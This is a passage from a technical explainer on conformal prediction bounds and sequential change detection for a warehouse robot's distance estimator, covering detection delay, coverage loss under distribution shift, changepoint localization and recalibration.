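The subscripts 0 and 1 on p and q denote probabilities before and after the change, while π₀ and π₁ are the long-run shares of safe frames and violations after the change. The leading term is thus the same as for a CUSUM that is given all four probabilities.

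At ordinary settings, a monitor that must learn the old rate from the data can take much longer to detect a change than the formula predicts. In a simulation with independent yes-or-no data, the rate rose from 30% to 50% after about 3,500 observations, and the detector's threshold was 100,000. The formula gives a delay of 132 observations, but a simplified version of the detector had a median delay of 314, because 3,500 observations still leave some doubt about the old rate.

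As with bets on ranks, an early change is the hardest to detect. For independent data, Saha and Ramdas prove that with T observations before the change and a PFA of at most α, the probability of detection can't exceed

(T × KL(P‖Q) + ln 2)/ln(1/α)

If the robot's violation rate per run rises from 5% to 15% after only 20 runs, this limit is 37% for a false-alarm probability of 1%. Engineers can avoid the problem by giving the monitor the calibration runs first, provided those runs represent the old conditions.

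Computing time is another obstacle, because the exact method keeps a bet for every past frame and the work per frame grows steadily. After one day, the robot would have to update 100,000 bets per frame for each candidate pair. The monitor also raises an alarm when violations become rarer, because it tests for any change in the transition probabilities.

*Sequential Change Detection under Markov Setup with Unknown Pre-change and Post-change Distributions* (2025) approaches the same problem differently, estimating the old distribution from observed frequencies and replacing the unknown new one with a universal code, a data-compression method that adapts to whatever it compresses. If this code compresses recent data better than a code based on the old frequencies would, the distribution has probably changed. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026) develops sequential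 tests for Markov chains with any finite number of states. Such chains could represent the robot's surroundings in more detail than "safe" and "violation".

### When suspicion changes the data

Many robots switch to a cautious fallback controller before the evidence is strong enough for an alarm. The switch alters the data the monitor receives, which can cause false alarms or hide a real change.

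Suppose the robot slows to half speed when the monitor finds signs of a change. The correlation between successive frames then rises from 0.9 to about 0.95. The variance of a mean becomes 38 times what it would be if the frames were independent, and each burst of violations lasts twice as many frames. A frame monitor tuned for normal speed will count the longer bursts as further evidence of a change. A monitor that ranks images can have the same problem if the calibration runs contain no slow driving.

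The fallback can also keep evidence of a shift from building up. Suppose again that each run gives one observation, and that under the new lamps the violation rate is 15% at normal speed and 5% at half speed. The robot slows down whenever the CUSUM total is above 2.3, which corresponds to tenfold evidence, and speeds up again when it falls below. On average, the total rises by 0.070 per run at normal speed and falls by 0.051 at half speed, so it hovers around 2.3. To reach 9.21, it would have to keep rising while the violation rate is 5%, which happens about as rarely as a false alarm. The robot therefore alternates between the two speeds, possibly for thousands of runs, and commits violations in about 9.2% of them, nearly twice the promised limit.

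The engineers can prevent this by placing no bet on fallback runs. The total then stays the same during those runs, and after a fixed number of them the robot returns to normal speed to collect more evidence. The ARL guarantee still holds because the monitor sets each bet before the run, and the bet may depend on earlier runs. Shin and colleagues allow even the changepoint and the new distribution to depend on earlier data.

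A model that adapts itself after an alarm creates a stronger feedback loop. In the experiments by Han and Qu, an alarm made the system partly reset what it had learned and adapt faster. On the weather stream, repeated alarms kept this response active during a brief disturbance. With one forecasting model, the final error rose from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1. With the other two models, the error grew uncontrollably in all six runs, although the experimenters had not altered the data.

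Adapting the model can also hide a change from the monitor. Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change and applied an e-detector to the residuals of a fixed model and those of an adapting model. Within 960 steps, the e-detector detected the change in 28 of 45 runs using the fixed model's residuals, but in none using those of the adapting model, which had already adjusted to the change. It raised no alarm in the 45 matching runs without a change. A robot that updates its distance estimator should therefore also run a fixed copy and monitor that copy's errors.

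## What the guarantee is worth between the change and the alarm

Every monitor needs time to detect a change, and the robot keeps working while evidence accumulates. The damage in that period depends on how far coverage falls and how many runs pass before the alarm.

### How far coverage can fall

Suppose the bound q stays fixed while the distribution changes from P to Q. "The score stays within q" is a single event, and by the definition of total variation distance its probability cannot differ between P and Q by more than TV(P, Q). Therefore

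Q(score ≤ q) ≥ P(score ≤ q) − TV(P, Q)

The first term on the right averages at least 1 − α over calibration sets, so average coverage after the change is at least 1 − α − TV(P, Q). *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) states this result and also gives a bound for individual calibration sets. With n calibration runs, coverage is at least 1 − α − TV(P, Q) − √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. If TV(P, Q) is 0.10, the robot's violation rate is therefore at most 15% on average, and at most about 20% for 99% of calibration sets.

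The relevant distance is between the old and new scores, not the images. If the new lamps make every image recognisably different, the total variation distance between old and new images is 1, and the bound guarantees only that coverage is at least −5%. The total variation distance between the scores may still be just 0.10. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) uses the Kolmogorov distance, which is never larger than the total variation distance and which the KS test estimates from samples. The Kolmogorov distance is sufficient because coverage depends only on the probability that a score is at most q.

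### Giving recent runs more weight

The simple bound assumes that all calibration runs follow one distribution and are independent of the new run. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, drop both assumptions. They give each calibration run i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and compute q from the weighted scores. Coverage is then at least

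1 − α − Σ w_i d_i/(1 + Σ w_i)

The term d_i is the total variation distance between the distribution of the list of all scores, including the new one, and its distribution after the new run is swapped with calibration run i. If the data are exchangeable, every d_i is zero, so unequal weights do not reduce coverage.

For independent runs, d_i is at most 2TV − TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of run i and the new run. If every distance is 0.10 and the weights are equal, the formula limits the loss of coverage to 19 percentage points. This is almost twice the simple bound because swapping run i with the new run changes the list in two places.

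The weighted version is more useful once the calibration data include runs from after the change. Suppose the engineers measure the true distances after every run, add the run to the calibration data, and give each run 99% of the weight of the next one. After 100 runs under the new lamps, the old runs make up at most 37% of the total weight, so coverage falls by at most 7 percentage points. After 300 runs, it falls by less than one point. If the data instead drift slowly, by at most 0.0001 in total variation distance per run, coverage never falls by more than 2 points.

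Barber and colleagues tested the weights on simulated sequences of 2,000 observations in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed twice. Ordinary conformal intervals with a target of 90% covered 83.5% of outcomes on average, and coverage fell steeply after each change. Weighting raised average coverage to 88.4%, and to 90.6% when the prediction model also gave recent data more weight.

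The bound can be far from the actual loss of coverage. It doesn't account for the direction of the change, so coverage may even rise if the errors become less variable. The bound is also weak for rare failures, because the distance adds to the permitted failure rate. A distance of 0.02 raises a limit of 5% to 7%, but a limit of 0.1% to 2.1%, which is 21 times as high. If the new data look nothing like the old, the bound is uninformative, and Barber and colleagues point out that no method could guarantee coverage in that case without further assumptions.

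### Extra violations before the alarm

The expected number of violations beyond the 5% that the guarantee allows is the rise in the violation rate multiplied by the detection delay. The table uses the first-order delay, ln(ARL)/KL, for a CUSUM designed for the new rate and an ARL of 10,000 runs.

| New violation rate | Runs before the alarm | Extra violations per run | Total extra violations |
|---|---|---|---|
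| 50% | 11 | 0.45 | 5 |
| 15% | 131 | 0.10 | 13 |
| 7% | 2,400 | 0.02 | 49 |

The smallest change does the most damage. For a small rise Δ from an old rate p, the KL divergence is approximately Δ²/(2p(1 − p)). Halving the rise therefore makes the delay four times as long but only halves the damage per run, so the total doubles:

extra violations ≈ 2p(1 − p) ln(ARL)/Δ

Tuning the thresholds by simulation shortens the delays to about 75 runs for 15% and 700 for 7%. The totals fall to about 8 and 14, but the smaller change still has the larger total.

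These figures are averages, so a particular robot may do worse. With the untuned threshold, about one robot in twenty would need more than 260 runs to detect a rise to 15%. By run 260, such a robot would have committed about 32 violations in all, compared with 20 at a typical alarm.

### The most damaging change

According to the formula, the total grows without limit as the change becomes smaller. In practice the robot's mission ends at some point, which also ends the damage. Suppose the mission lasts H runs and the change comes at the start, which leaves the most time for violations. If no alarm comes before the end, the robot commits ΔH extra violations. The total is therefore approximately the smaller of ΔH and 2p(1 − p) ln(ARL)/Δ. As Δ grows, the first expression rises and the second falls, so the worst change is the one that makes them equal:

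Δ* = √(2p(1 − p) ln(ARL)/H)

extra violations = Δ*H = √(2p(1 − p) · H · ln(ARL))

Over a mission of 10,000 runs, the violation rate rises from 5% to 5.94% in the worst case, which adds about 94 violations to the 500 that the guarantee allows. A mission four times as long has twice as many extra violations, so the excess per run halves. Liang and colleagues prove that, under any method, the worst-case total coverage error grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of runs.

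The 94 figure is pessimistic for a monitor designed for the actual size of the change. A CUSUM designed for the worst change, with its threshold tuned to an ARL of exactly 10,000, would allow roughly 17 extra violations. But the engineers don't know the size of the change, and a CUSUM designed for a rise to 15% takes about 7,000 runs on average to detect a rise to 7%. It would allow roughly 105 extra violations during the mission.

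A violation rate of 5.94% is also consistent with the calibration, so it doesn't necessarily mean that anything in the warehouse has changed.

### What the operators can promise for a mission

If the conditions change at most once and the robot stops at the alarm, the expected number of violations in 10,000 runs is at most about 594, or 5.9% of runs. This figure is approximate because it comes from a first-order formula, and the old rate of 5% is itself an average over calibration sets.

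No comparable guarantee holds for each run. Fang (2026) proves in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* that, for any method that issues bounded prediction sets, some shift makes the next set miss the true value almost certainly. The method must fix that set before any data from the new distribution arrive, so an unexpected shift can move the true value far outside it. One such failure raises the average miss probability over τ runs by at most 1/τ, so Fang guarantees averages instead.

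Even an average is hard to protect at the beginning. To keep the average miss probability at or below 5% at every moment and under every possible shift, a method must issue sets that contain every possible value before run 20. Any smaller set could be certain to miss after a shift, and one certain miss in fewer than 20 runs would put the average above 5%.

An average is also of little use if one violation destroys the robot. At a violation rate of 5%, the robot would have only a 36% chance of surviving 20 runs, even without a change. To survive 10,000 runs with 99% probability, it needs a violation rate of about one in a million, and a conformal bound at that level requires about a million calibration runs. A monitor that counts violations can't help, because the first violation it counts has already destroyed the robot. The engineers would have to monitor something that changes earlier,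 such as errors that come close to the bound.

### Why silence is weak evidence

When a monitor raises no alarm, conditions may be unchanged, or they may have changed in a way the monitor can't detect. To tell these cases apart, engineers need to know the monitor's power, which is the probability that it raises an alarm after a change of a given size.

The 110-run window with an alarm at 12 violations detects a rate of 15% with 91% probability and a rate of 7% with 8% probability. Suppose the engineers consider it equally likely that the rate is still 5% or has risen to 15%. After one window without an alarm, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 8%. If the higher rate is 7% instead, its probability falls only to 48%, so the lack of an alarm is almost no evidence against it.

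*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) derives formulas for the power of drift tests on categorical data and for the sample size needed to reach a chosen power.

Popular monitors can have very little power. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) ran five drift detectors daily on census data with 14 variables and gradually shifted people's ages by 5 to 20 years. MMD with its default settings raised fewer than one false alarm per 30 days on average but detected almost none of the shifts. A KS test, which also raised few false alarms, detected up to 90% of them. An operator who checked only the false alarm rate would not have noticed the problem with MMD.

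Without labels, a test can have low power because of the kind of shift it faces. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proves that its own test has low power against one class of shifts that make a model worse.

### A margin for small changes

Since small changes can go undetected for thousands of runs, engineers can make the bound wide enough to cover them from the start. Robust conformal prediction does this by assuming that the new distribution lies within a stated distance ε of the old one. The distance is usually an f-divergence,

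D_f(Q, P) = ∫ f(dQ/dP) dP

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice f(z) = ½|z − 1| gives the total variation distance, and f(z) = z ln z gives the KL divergence.

Let g(β) be the lowest coverage a bound can have after the shift if its coverage was β before. For total variation distance, g(β) = max(0, β − ε), as derived above. To keep 95% coverage with ε = 0.02, the engineers calibrate for 97%, using the 970th smallest of the 999 scores instead of the 950th. If the scores were absolute values of normally distributed errors, q would grow by about 11%.

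The margin must be smaller than the permitted violation rate. With ε = 0.05, the engineers would need 100% coverage under the old conditions, and the only valid bound would be infinite. A margin therefore can't maintain the 5% limit under a shift as large as the one that raises the violation rate to 15%.

Zhao and colleagues used this method to predict, during a run, whether a simulated Franka robot arm would complete its task correctly. The arm had to pick up a small box, present it to a human inspector and put it down at a target, moving slowly whenever the box was near the person. They wrote the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time that also measures by how much a run meets or misses them.

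1. Observe the first 400 time steps of a run, and let a neural network predict the remaining 516.
2. Compute the margin of the predicted run.
3. Subtract a safety allowance from the predicted margin. The calibration score is the predicted margin minus the true one, so the allowance is a high quantile of these scores.
4. If the result is still positive, conclude that the run will meet the requirement with a probability of at least 80%.

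Calibration used 1,500 simulated runs in which the box started at a random position in a 20 by 20 centimetre square. For the test runs, the square moved by one centimetre along each axis. This shift gives a total variation distance of about 0.10 between the distributions of starting positions, but the estimated distance between the score distributions was at most 0.051. With ε set to 0.051, the allowance is the 1,278th smallest score instead of the 1,201st. The experiment repeated the calibration 50 times, with 200 test runs each time.

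A second version bounds each elementary condition separately, so an engineer can see which part of the task is likely to fail. It used ε = 0.076 and covered more than the required 80% of test runs. An earlier version of the method divided the permitted 20% failure probability among the 13 predicted time steps, which would have allowed a shift of only 0.015. The new version treats the largest normalised error over all steps as one score, so the full 20% is available.

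The margin made a clear difference in a simpler example, predicting an aircraft's altitude. The standard deviation of the noise rose from 3 to 3.5 feet, which produced a distance of 0.142 between the scores. Of the two direct methods, only the one with the margin reached 80% coverage.

The weak point is the choice of ε. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from 800 runs before the shift and 800 after it, data that engineers don't have before deployment. They say they made this estimate to validate the method, and that in practice ε acts as a tuning parameter.

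Total variation distance also exaggerates some harmless shifts. If a sensor always returned the same error and that error grew by one millimetre, the distance would be 1, its maximum. *When Environments Shift* (2026), on robot planning, instead describes using the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows every score to move by a small amount and a small share of scores to move anywhere. The engineers can then take a slightly higher rank and add that small amount to q.

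### Combining the margin with an alarm

A margin covers small changes, and an alarm detects large ones quickly. Together they also keep the damage from growing with the length of the mission.

1. Use the 970th smallest score as the bound, so that the violation rate under the old conditions is about 3%, while the promise to the operators remains 5%.
2. Monitor violations of this wider bound with a CUSUM designed for a rise from 3% to 8%, with the usual threshold of 9.21.
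3. Stop the robot at the alarm.

The CUSUM total gains 0.98 with each violation and loses 0.053 with each safe run, so it rises on average only if the violation rate exceeds about 5.1%. A change within the margin therefore rarely causes a quick alarm. If the rate climbs to 8%, the alarm takes about 309 runs, and the robot commits 309 × 0.03 ≈ 9 more violations than the promised 5% rate would allow. The delay falls to about 90 runs at 15% and about 20 runs at 50%, but the excess is still about 9 violations.

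The excess stays constant because the extra violations per run and the average climb of the total are both proportional to how far the rate is above roughly 5%. At rates barely above 5%, the total climbs very slowly, but each run adds little to the excess, and chance eventually triggers an alarm. The worst case is about 10 extra violations for a mission of any length, compared with 94 in 10,000 runs without the margin.

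This is consistent with the square-root limit of Liang and colleagues, because their measure also counts coverage above the target as an error. The combined scheme's coverage is 2 percentage points too high in every ordinary run, so the robot keeps a greater distance from obstacles. The scheme also tolerates an unlucky calibration. If the true rate under the old conditions is 4% instead of 3%, the ARL remains above 10,000 runs.

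The calculation requires measuring the true distance after every run. If the monitor receives only images, the margin still covers small shifts in the scores, but the damage from larger shifts is unbounded because the images may not reveal them.

### Alarms that come before the loss

An alarm based on inputs may also improve on counting violations by coming before coverage falls. In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) measured this lead for classifiers of graphs, which are networks of points and connections, using conformal prediction sets calibrated for 90% coverage. A second model marks the connections on which the classifier relies. One monitor, the mass channel, checks whether the classifier relies less on the connections that used to matter. The other, the distributional channel, checks whether its reliance has moved to other types of connection.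 Neither monitor uses labels after calibration.

In the simulated data, the classifier could recognise a graph of the target class from either of two patterns. Gradual changes damaged the first pattern and later the second. The table gives the median lead over 30 runs per type of change, measured in steps of one 64-graph batch each. A negative lead means the alarm came after the loss of coverage.

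| Change | Mass channel alone | Both channels |
|---|---|---|
| Connections gradually thinned out | 9 | 14.5 |
| Points removed | 13 | 13 |
| Points replaced | 8 | 8 |
| Connections rerouted through new points | −14 | 8.5 |
| Both patterns destroyed at once | −1 | 0 |
| More background connections | no alarm in 30 runs | alarm in 29 of 30 runs |

The lead exists because the classifier switches to the second pattern while its predictions are still correct. It can't be longer than this transitional phase, which a sudden change doesn't have. The classifier must also be able to work with the second pattern alone. Of 30 trained classifiers, 18 passed a test of this ability before the drift. Their median lead was 29 steps with points removed. The other 12 had a median lead of −3.5 steps across the gradual changes.

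The last row shows that the absence of an alarm doesn't mean the guarantee still holds. Coverage collapsed in all 30 runs, but the mass channel raised no alarm because the added connections harmed the predictions without changing what the classifier relied on. The distributional channel detected this change, but Szandala and Raczkowski added it to the combined alarm only after the mass channel had failed on the rerouted connections. The combined alarm went off falsely in one of ten new runs with a harmless change.

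On real Bitcoin transactions with an artificial two-stage drift, the mass channel raised an alarm in all 15 runs and in none of 15 runs without drift. The alarm came a median of 27 steps before accuracy fell. The lead was measured against accuracy because the prediction sets had become too large to be informative. The data also include the real shutdown of a darknet market, after which coverage for illicit transactions collapsed, but neither channel gave a warning in any of 15 repetitions.

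In the warehouse, an early warning is therefore plausible when dust slowly covers the lens, provided the estimator can at first rely on other features of the image. New lamps installed overnight change the lighting abruptly, so the robot has only its margin to rely on until the alarm.

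## Restoring the guarantee after an alarm

After an alarm, the engineers no longer know how often the robot exceeds its error bound. Restoring the guarantee takes five steps.

1. Switch the robot to a safe mode that doesn't rely on the bound, such as driving at half speed under human supervision.
2. Estimate when the conditions changed.
3. Collect runs from the new conditions and measure the true distances.
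4. Compute a new bound from these runs.
5. Restart the monitor with the new runs as its reference.

### Locating the change

The alarm time is a poor estimate of the changepoint because the evidence takes time to build up. With the CUSUM designed for a 15% violation rate, the alarm comes about 131 runs after the lamps change. Engineers who treated the alarm as the changepoint would count those runs as normal. The alarm may also be false, in which case there is no changepoint to estimate.

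A confidence set lists every run at which the change could plausibly have begun. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* proves that if the monitor has a finite ARL, no set of runs up to the alarm can be guaranteed to contain the changepoint with 90% probability, because after a false alarm the change is still in the future. The paper therefore guarantees 90% coverage only among alarms that come after the change.

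1. Take each run t up to the alarm as a candidate for the first run under the new conditions.
2. If the change really came later, the runs from t onwards begin with old data. Multiply the ratios P(x)/Q(x) forwards from t and record the highest product.
3. If the change really came earlier, the runs just before t are new data. Multiply the ratios Q(x)/P(x) backwards from t − 1 and record the highest product.
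4. Keep t in the set if both products stay below 2/(α r_t), where r_t is the probability of no alarm before run t when nothing changes.

The 2 accounts for the two tests. The factor r_t raises the limit for late candidates so that the guarantee stays valid among the alarms that count. Engineers can estimate it by running the monitor on simulated data. For the robot, r_t is close to 1, so the limit at 90% confidence is about 20, or 3.0 on a log scale. On that scale, each old run adds 0.051 to the evidence against a candidate that is too early, and each new run adds 0.070 to the evidence against one that is too late. The set therefore extends from about 60 runs before the true change to about 43 runs after it.

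*Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) uses ranks to avoid having to know P and Q. If the change began at run t, the runs from t onwards are exchangeable, and so are the runs before t. For each candidate t, one gambler bets on conformal p-values computed forwards from t, and another bets on conformal p-values computed backwards from t − 1. The candidate stays in the set if neither gambler's wealth grows too large. With an error probability of 5% for each direction, the set covers the changepoint in at least 90% of cases where the alarm follows the change. If the monitor also has a PFA of at most 1%, the set covers the changepoint in at least 89% of all cases.

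The table gives results for normally distributed data whose mean rises at observation 500. Every set has a target coverage of 90%.

| What the method knows | Rise in standard deviations | Coverage | Average set size | Average delay of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both distributions | 1 | 94% | 12 | 13 |
| Only limits on the two means | 1 | 98% | 24 | 24 |
| Neither distribution | 2 | 93% | 11 | 40 |
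| Neither distribution | 1 | 96% | 26 | 67 |

The monitors in the last two rows had a much higher threshold, and their set sizes include only alarms that came at least 31 observations after the change. A quick alarm leaves little new data for locating the change. When Saha and Ramdas lowered the threshold from 50,000 to 10,000 for the larger rise, the alarm came about five observations earlier, but the average set grew to 21 observations.

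False alarms can greatly reduce overall coverage. In a test with known distributions and a rise of half a standard deviation, *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* reports 90% coverage among alarms that followed the change, but only 55% among all alarms, because many came before the change.

Runs before the earliest member of the set probably belong to the old conditions. In an experiment where red wines replaced white ones from the 400th bottle, Saha and Ramdas could certify the first 386 bottles as white with 90% confidence. Runs after the latest member probably belong to the new conditions, which makes them candidates for recalibration. Both inferences assume an abrupt change. If dust gradually covers the lens, the runs after any given point aren't exchangeable.

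### How many new runs a bound needs

A 5% bound needs at least 19 new scores, which the robot can collect in less than a fifth of a day. The bound is then the largest of the 19. Its coverage follows the Beta distribution introduced in the first section, with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points, and the true violation rate is above 10% in 14% of cases. With 99 scores, or one day of runs, the standard deviation falls to 2.2 points and the chance of a rate above 10% falls to 2.5%. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) gives a criterion for how many scores a chosen precision requires. The warehouse needs about 1,300 runs, or 13 days, to bring the coverage within one point of 95% with 90% probability.

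Engineers who can't wait that long can choose a higher rank, as they could for the original bound. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) gives a rule for choosing the rank, either for all future runs or for a window of fixed length. With 99 scores, using the 98th smallest instead of the usual 95th keeps the long-run violation rate at or below 5% with 90% confidence. For 99% confidence, engineers need the largest score. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) also changes the rank when scores are scarce, while *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) adds synthetic data instead.

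Including old runs makes the sample larger but can make the bound too small. Suppose a share c of the scores comes from before the change and all of these lie below the new bound. The 5% of scores above the bound all come from new runs, so the violation rate among new runs is about 5%/(1 − c). If a third of the scores are old, that rate is 7.5%. Leaving out some new runs by mistake only makes the sample smaller, so the engineers should start the sample after the latest change point in the confidence set.

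### Why the runs that caused the alarm are biased

Even if every run in the sample follows the new distribution, the runs before the alarm aren't a fair sample, because their outcomes determined when the alarm came. A CUSUM total can cross its threshold only after a violation, so the last run is always a violation. The observed violation rate also depends on how long the alarm happened to take. If the true rate is 15% and the total starts from zero at the change, an alarm after 60 runs requires about 13 violations, or 22%, while an alarm after 260 runs requires about 32, or 12%. A bound computed from these runs will tend to be too large after a quick alarm and too small after a slow one.

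*Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* warns that estimates from the runs between the confidence set and the alarm have no valid coverage, since the start and end of that stretch both depend on the data. The paper instead computes an interval for the new distribution's parameter from every candidate changepoint in the set and takes the union. Each interval comes from a confidence sequence, so it remains valid even when the stopping time depends on the data. The union would give the engineers a valid range for the new violation rate, though a wide one after a quick alarm.

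The simplest way to get a new bound is to discard all runs up to the alarm and collect fresh ones. The fresh runs must resemble future operation. If the robot drives at half speed during recalibration, the new bound is guaranteed to hold only at half speed, so a person should supervise some runs at normal speed.

Sample splitting avoids the wait. The engineers toss a coin for each run and send it either to the monitor or to a reserve that the monitor never uses. If the runs are independent, the reserved scores are independent of the alarm and the estimated changepoint. But the monitor receives only half of the runs, so the delay doubles to about 262 runs and the robot commits 26 extra violations instead of 13. At the alarm, the reserve contains about 90 usable scores. A day of supervised runs after the alarm provides slightly more data with less risk.

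### Reweighting the old runs

Under a covariate shift, the old scores remain informative because the relation between images and distances hasn't changed. Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives each old run the weight

w(x) = Q_X(x)/P_X(x)

where P_X and Q_X are the densities of the inputs before and after the change. For a new input x, the bound is the smallest score s that satisfies

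Σ_{i: s_i ≤ s} w(x_i) ≥ (1 − α)(Σ_i w(x_i) + w(x))

If all weights are 1, this is the ordinary bound. In the earlier example where dim runs grow to half of all runs, the unequal weights reduce the precision of the 999 runs to that of about 360 equally weighted ones.

The engineers rarely know the densities, but they can train a classifier to distinguish old images from new ones and calculate the ratio from its output probabilities.

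Reweighting fails where the old data are too sparse. Suppose only 5 of the 999 calibration runs were dim. Each dim run then has a weight of about 100, and a new dim run takes 9% of the total weight, leaving 91% for the old scores. That is less than the required 95%, so the bound is infinite, which amounts to abstaining. If no calibration run was dim, the true ratio is infinite in dim light. An estimated ratio may still be finite and can produce a bound that looks normal but has no justification.

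*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets with a target coverage of 95%. The severe shifts included concrete older than any specimen in the training data and a new type of engine fault. Under these shifts, the average coverage of the 11 methods that always give an interval fell to between 40% and 75%. The twelfth, the weighted method, stayed close to 95% on the cases it answered, but it abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% in the five datasets that required extrapolation. For concrete, it covered only 67% of the few cases it answered.

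Exact weights led to abstention just as often as estimated ones, so better estimates of the ratio would not have helped. The abstentions occurred because few old cases resembled the new ones. Lawal and colleagues also found that improvements on the old data did not predict improvements under severe shift, so the engineers can't choose a method by testing it on old runs.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled new data to reweight the calibration scores, without assuming a particular kind of shift. The method greatly reduced the coverage error in every case with at least 100 calibration scores, but with 30 it made little difference or slightly reduced coverage.

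### Adapting to mild shifts with WATCH

Reweighting can also start before an alarm. WATCH, the monitor that Prinster and colleagues developed, runs two betting-based tests, one on the ranks of the prediction errors and the other on the ranks of the inputs.

1. At first, all calibration runs have equal weight.
2. When the gambler on inputs becomes rich enough, the system freezes the calibration set and starts to estimate density ratios with a classifier.
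3. It uses these weights for both the prediction intervals and the p-values. The weighted p-value of a new score is the share of the total weight that belongs to larger scores, with ties broken at random.
4. If the reweighting is correct, the p-values are uniform again and the gambler on errors can't expect to profit.
5. If the gambler on errors still becomes rich, the system raises an alarm. It diagnoses an extreme covariate shift if the gambler on inputs has also become rich, and a concept shift otherwise.

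In a test on US medical spending data, a shift made the cases easier to predict. An ordinary conformal martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, while WATCH raised none, narrowed its prediction intervals and kept coverage at the 90% target. On CIFAR-10 images with artificial changes in brightness, WATCH raised an alarm only at the most severe of the three levels.

Prinster and colleagues also compared how quickly WATCH and the risk monitors of Podkopaev and Ramdas detect harmful concept shifts. The table gives the average detection delay, measured in observations, over 200 repetitions.

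| Dataset | WATCH, PFA 1% | Risk monitor, PFA 1% | WATCH, ARL 20,000 | Risk monitor, ARL 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The large advantage under a PFA limit mostly disappears under an ARL requirement, where the risk monitor also restarts its tests. An ordinary conformal martingale was as fast as WATCH throughout, so the weights help avoid unnecessary alarms but do not speed up detection.

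The diagnosis can be wrong when several things change at once. For example, a longer camera lens changes both the images and how they relate to distance. Both of WATCH's betting tests would then raise an alarm, and WATCH would report an extreme covariate shift even though the old labels no longer apply.

A later revision of the paper added an assumption called bag sufficiency, which requires that each new observation does not depend on the order of earlier observations, given the collection of those observations. Without this assumption, each weighted p-value is still uniform, but the p-values may depend on each other, so the bets may not be fair. Prinster and colleagues found the gap while reviewing their theory with the AI model Claude Opus 5, and the revision includes a counterexample with three observations. Independent runs satisfy the assumption, so the covariate-shift method and the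 experiments are unaffected. The assumption can fail if each run depends on the one just before it. The false-alarm guarantee also assumes correct density ratios, so an alarm may mean only that the classifier estimated them badly.

### The error budget over repeated cycles

Each recalibration draws a new sample, which adds another chance that the bound will miss its target. If this happens for 1% of calibration sets, the probability of at least one miss in ten independent cycles is 9.6%. To keep the probability of any miss below 1% over any number of cycles, engineers can allow the i-th cycle a miss probability of 1%/(i(i + 1)), since these probabilities sum to 1% over infinitely many cycles. Each cycle then needs a more cautious bound or more data than the last.

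The same division works for a PFA limit, but it slows detection. The gambler must reach a wealth of 200 in the first cycle and 11,000 in the tenth. For a change immediately after a restart, the first-order delay rises from about 75 runs to 132. An ARL requirement doesn't become stricter from cycle to cycle. If every restarted monitor has an ARL of at least 10,000 runs, ten false alarms take at least 100,000 runs on average. Prinster and colleagues offer an SR version of WATCH for this kind of staged monitoring.

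Small recalibration samples can cause further alarms. With 99 scores and the usual rank, about one recalibration in ten leaves the robot with a true violation rate above 8%. At 8%, the CUSUM designed for a rise from 5% to 15% raises an alarm about once every 2,000 runs, even if conditions stay the same. If the engineers then recalibrate on another 99 runs, they take the same risk again. They can avoid this by using the first 99 runs to set a cautious temporary bound and replacing it once they have several hundred more.

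Genuine changes also cause violations that count toward the limit promised to the operators. At 13 extra violations per change, four changes a year add 52, compared with the 1,825 that the 5% limit allows in 36,500 runs.

### Choosing a response

Recalibration restores the coverage but doesn't make the estimates more accurate. If the new lamps double the robot's errors, the new bound may be valid but too large for the robot to pass through narrow aisles. Retraining the estimator or changing the lamps back might then be better.

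Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, automate this choice for classifiers. Their controller estimates the probabilities of no drift, covariate shift, concept shift and a shift within one subgroup. It then obtains labels for a random sample of recent cases and computes an upper bound on the current error rate. If this bound is within the permitted limit, the controller chooses among actions that need few resources, such as recalibrating or requesting more labels. If not, it hands cases to a person and schedules a return to an earlier model or a full retraining. A waiting period prevents it from repeating these resource-intensive actions too often.

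The table shows results for tissue scans from a changing sequence of hospitals, with an error limit of 20% and labels that arrive 50 steps late. In the paper's cost units, recalibrating costs 0.2, returning to an earlier model costs 1.5 and retraining costs 12.

| Strategy | Total cost | Safety breaches | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
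| Adapt continuously | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Controller without the error bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Full controller | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

All five strategies detected the drift after 18 to 35 steps, so most of the difference in recovery time comes from how they responded. Checking the error rate with labels reduced breaches from seven to none. But the guarantee applies to the average error over a recent window, so a sudden rise can go undetected until enough new cases have entered the window. The controller also chooses actions using a table of expected benefits, which engineers must estimate from past or simulated drift.

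A 20% limit is much easier to verify than the warehouse's 5%. If the robot's violation rate after recalibration is 3%, the engineers need about 600 measured runs to confirm with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, even with the best bet size. Until then, the controller's rule would keep the robot in its safe mode.

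## Adapting the bound continuously or stopping on an alarm

Recalibration after an alarm takes the robot out of normal operation for a day or more. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) avoids this interruption by adjusting the bound a little after every run, raising it after a violation and lowering it slightly after a safe run. This pulls the violation rate back towards its target without anyone detecting a change.

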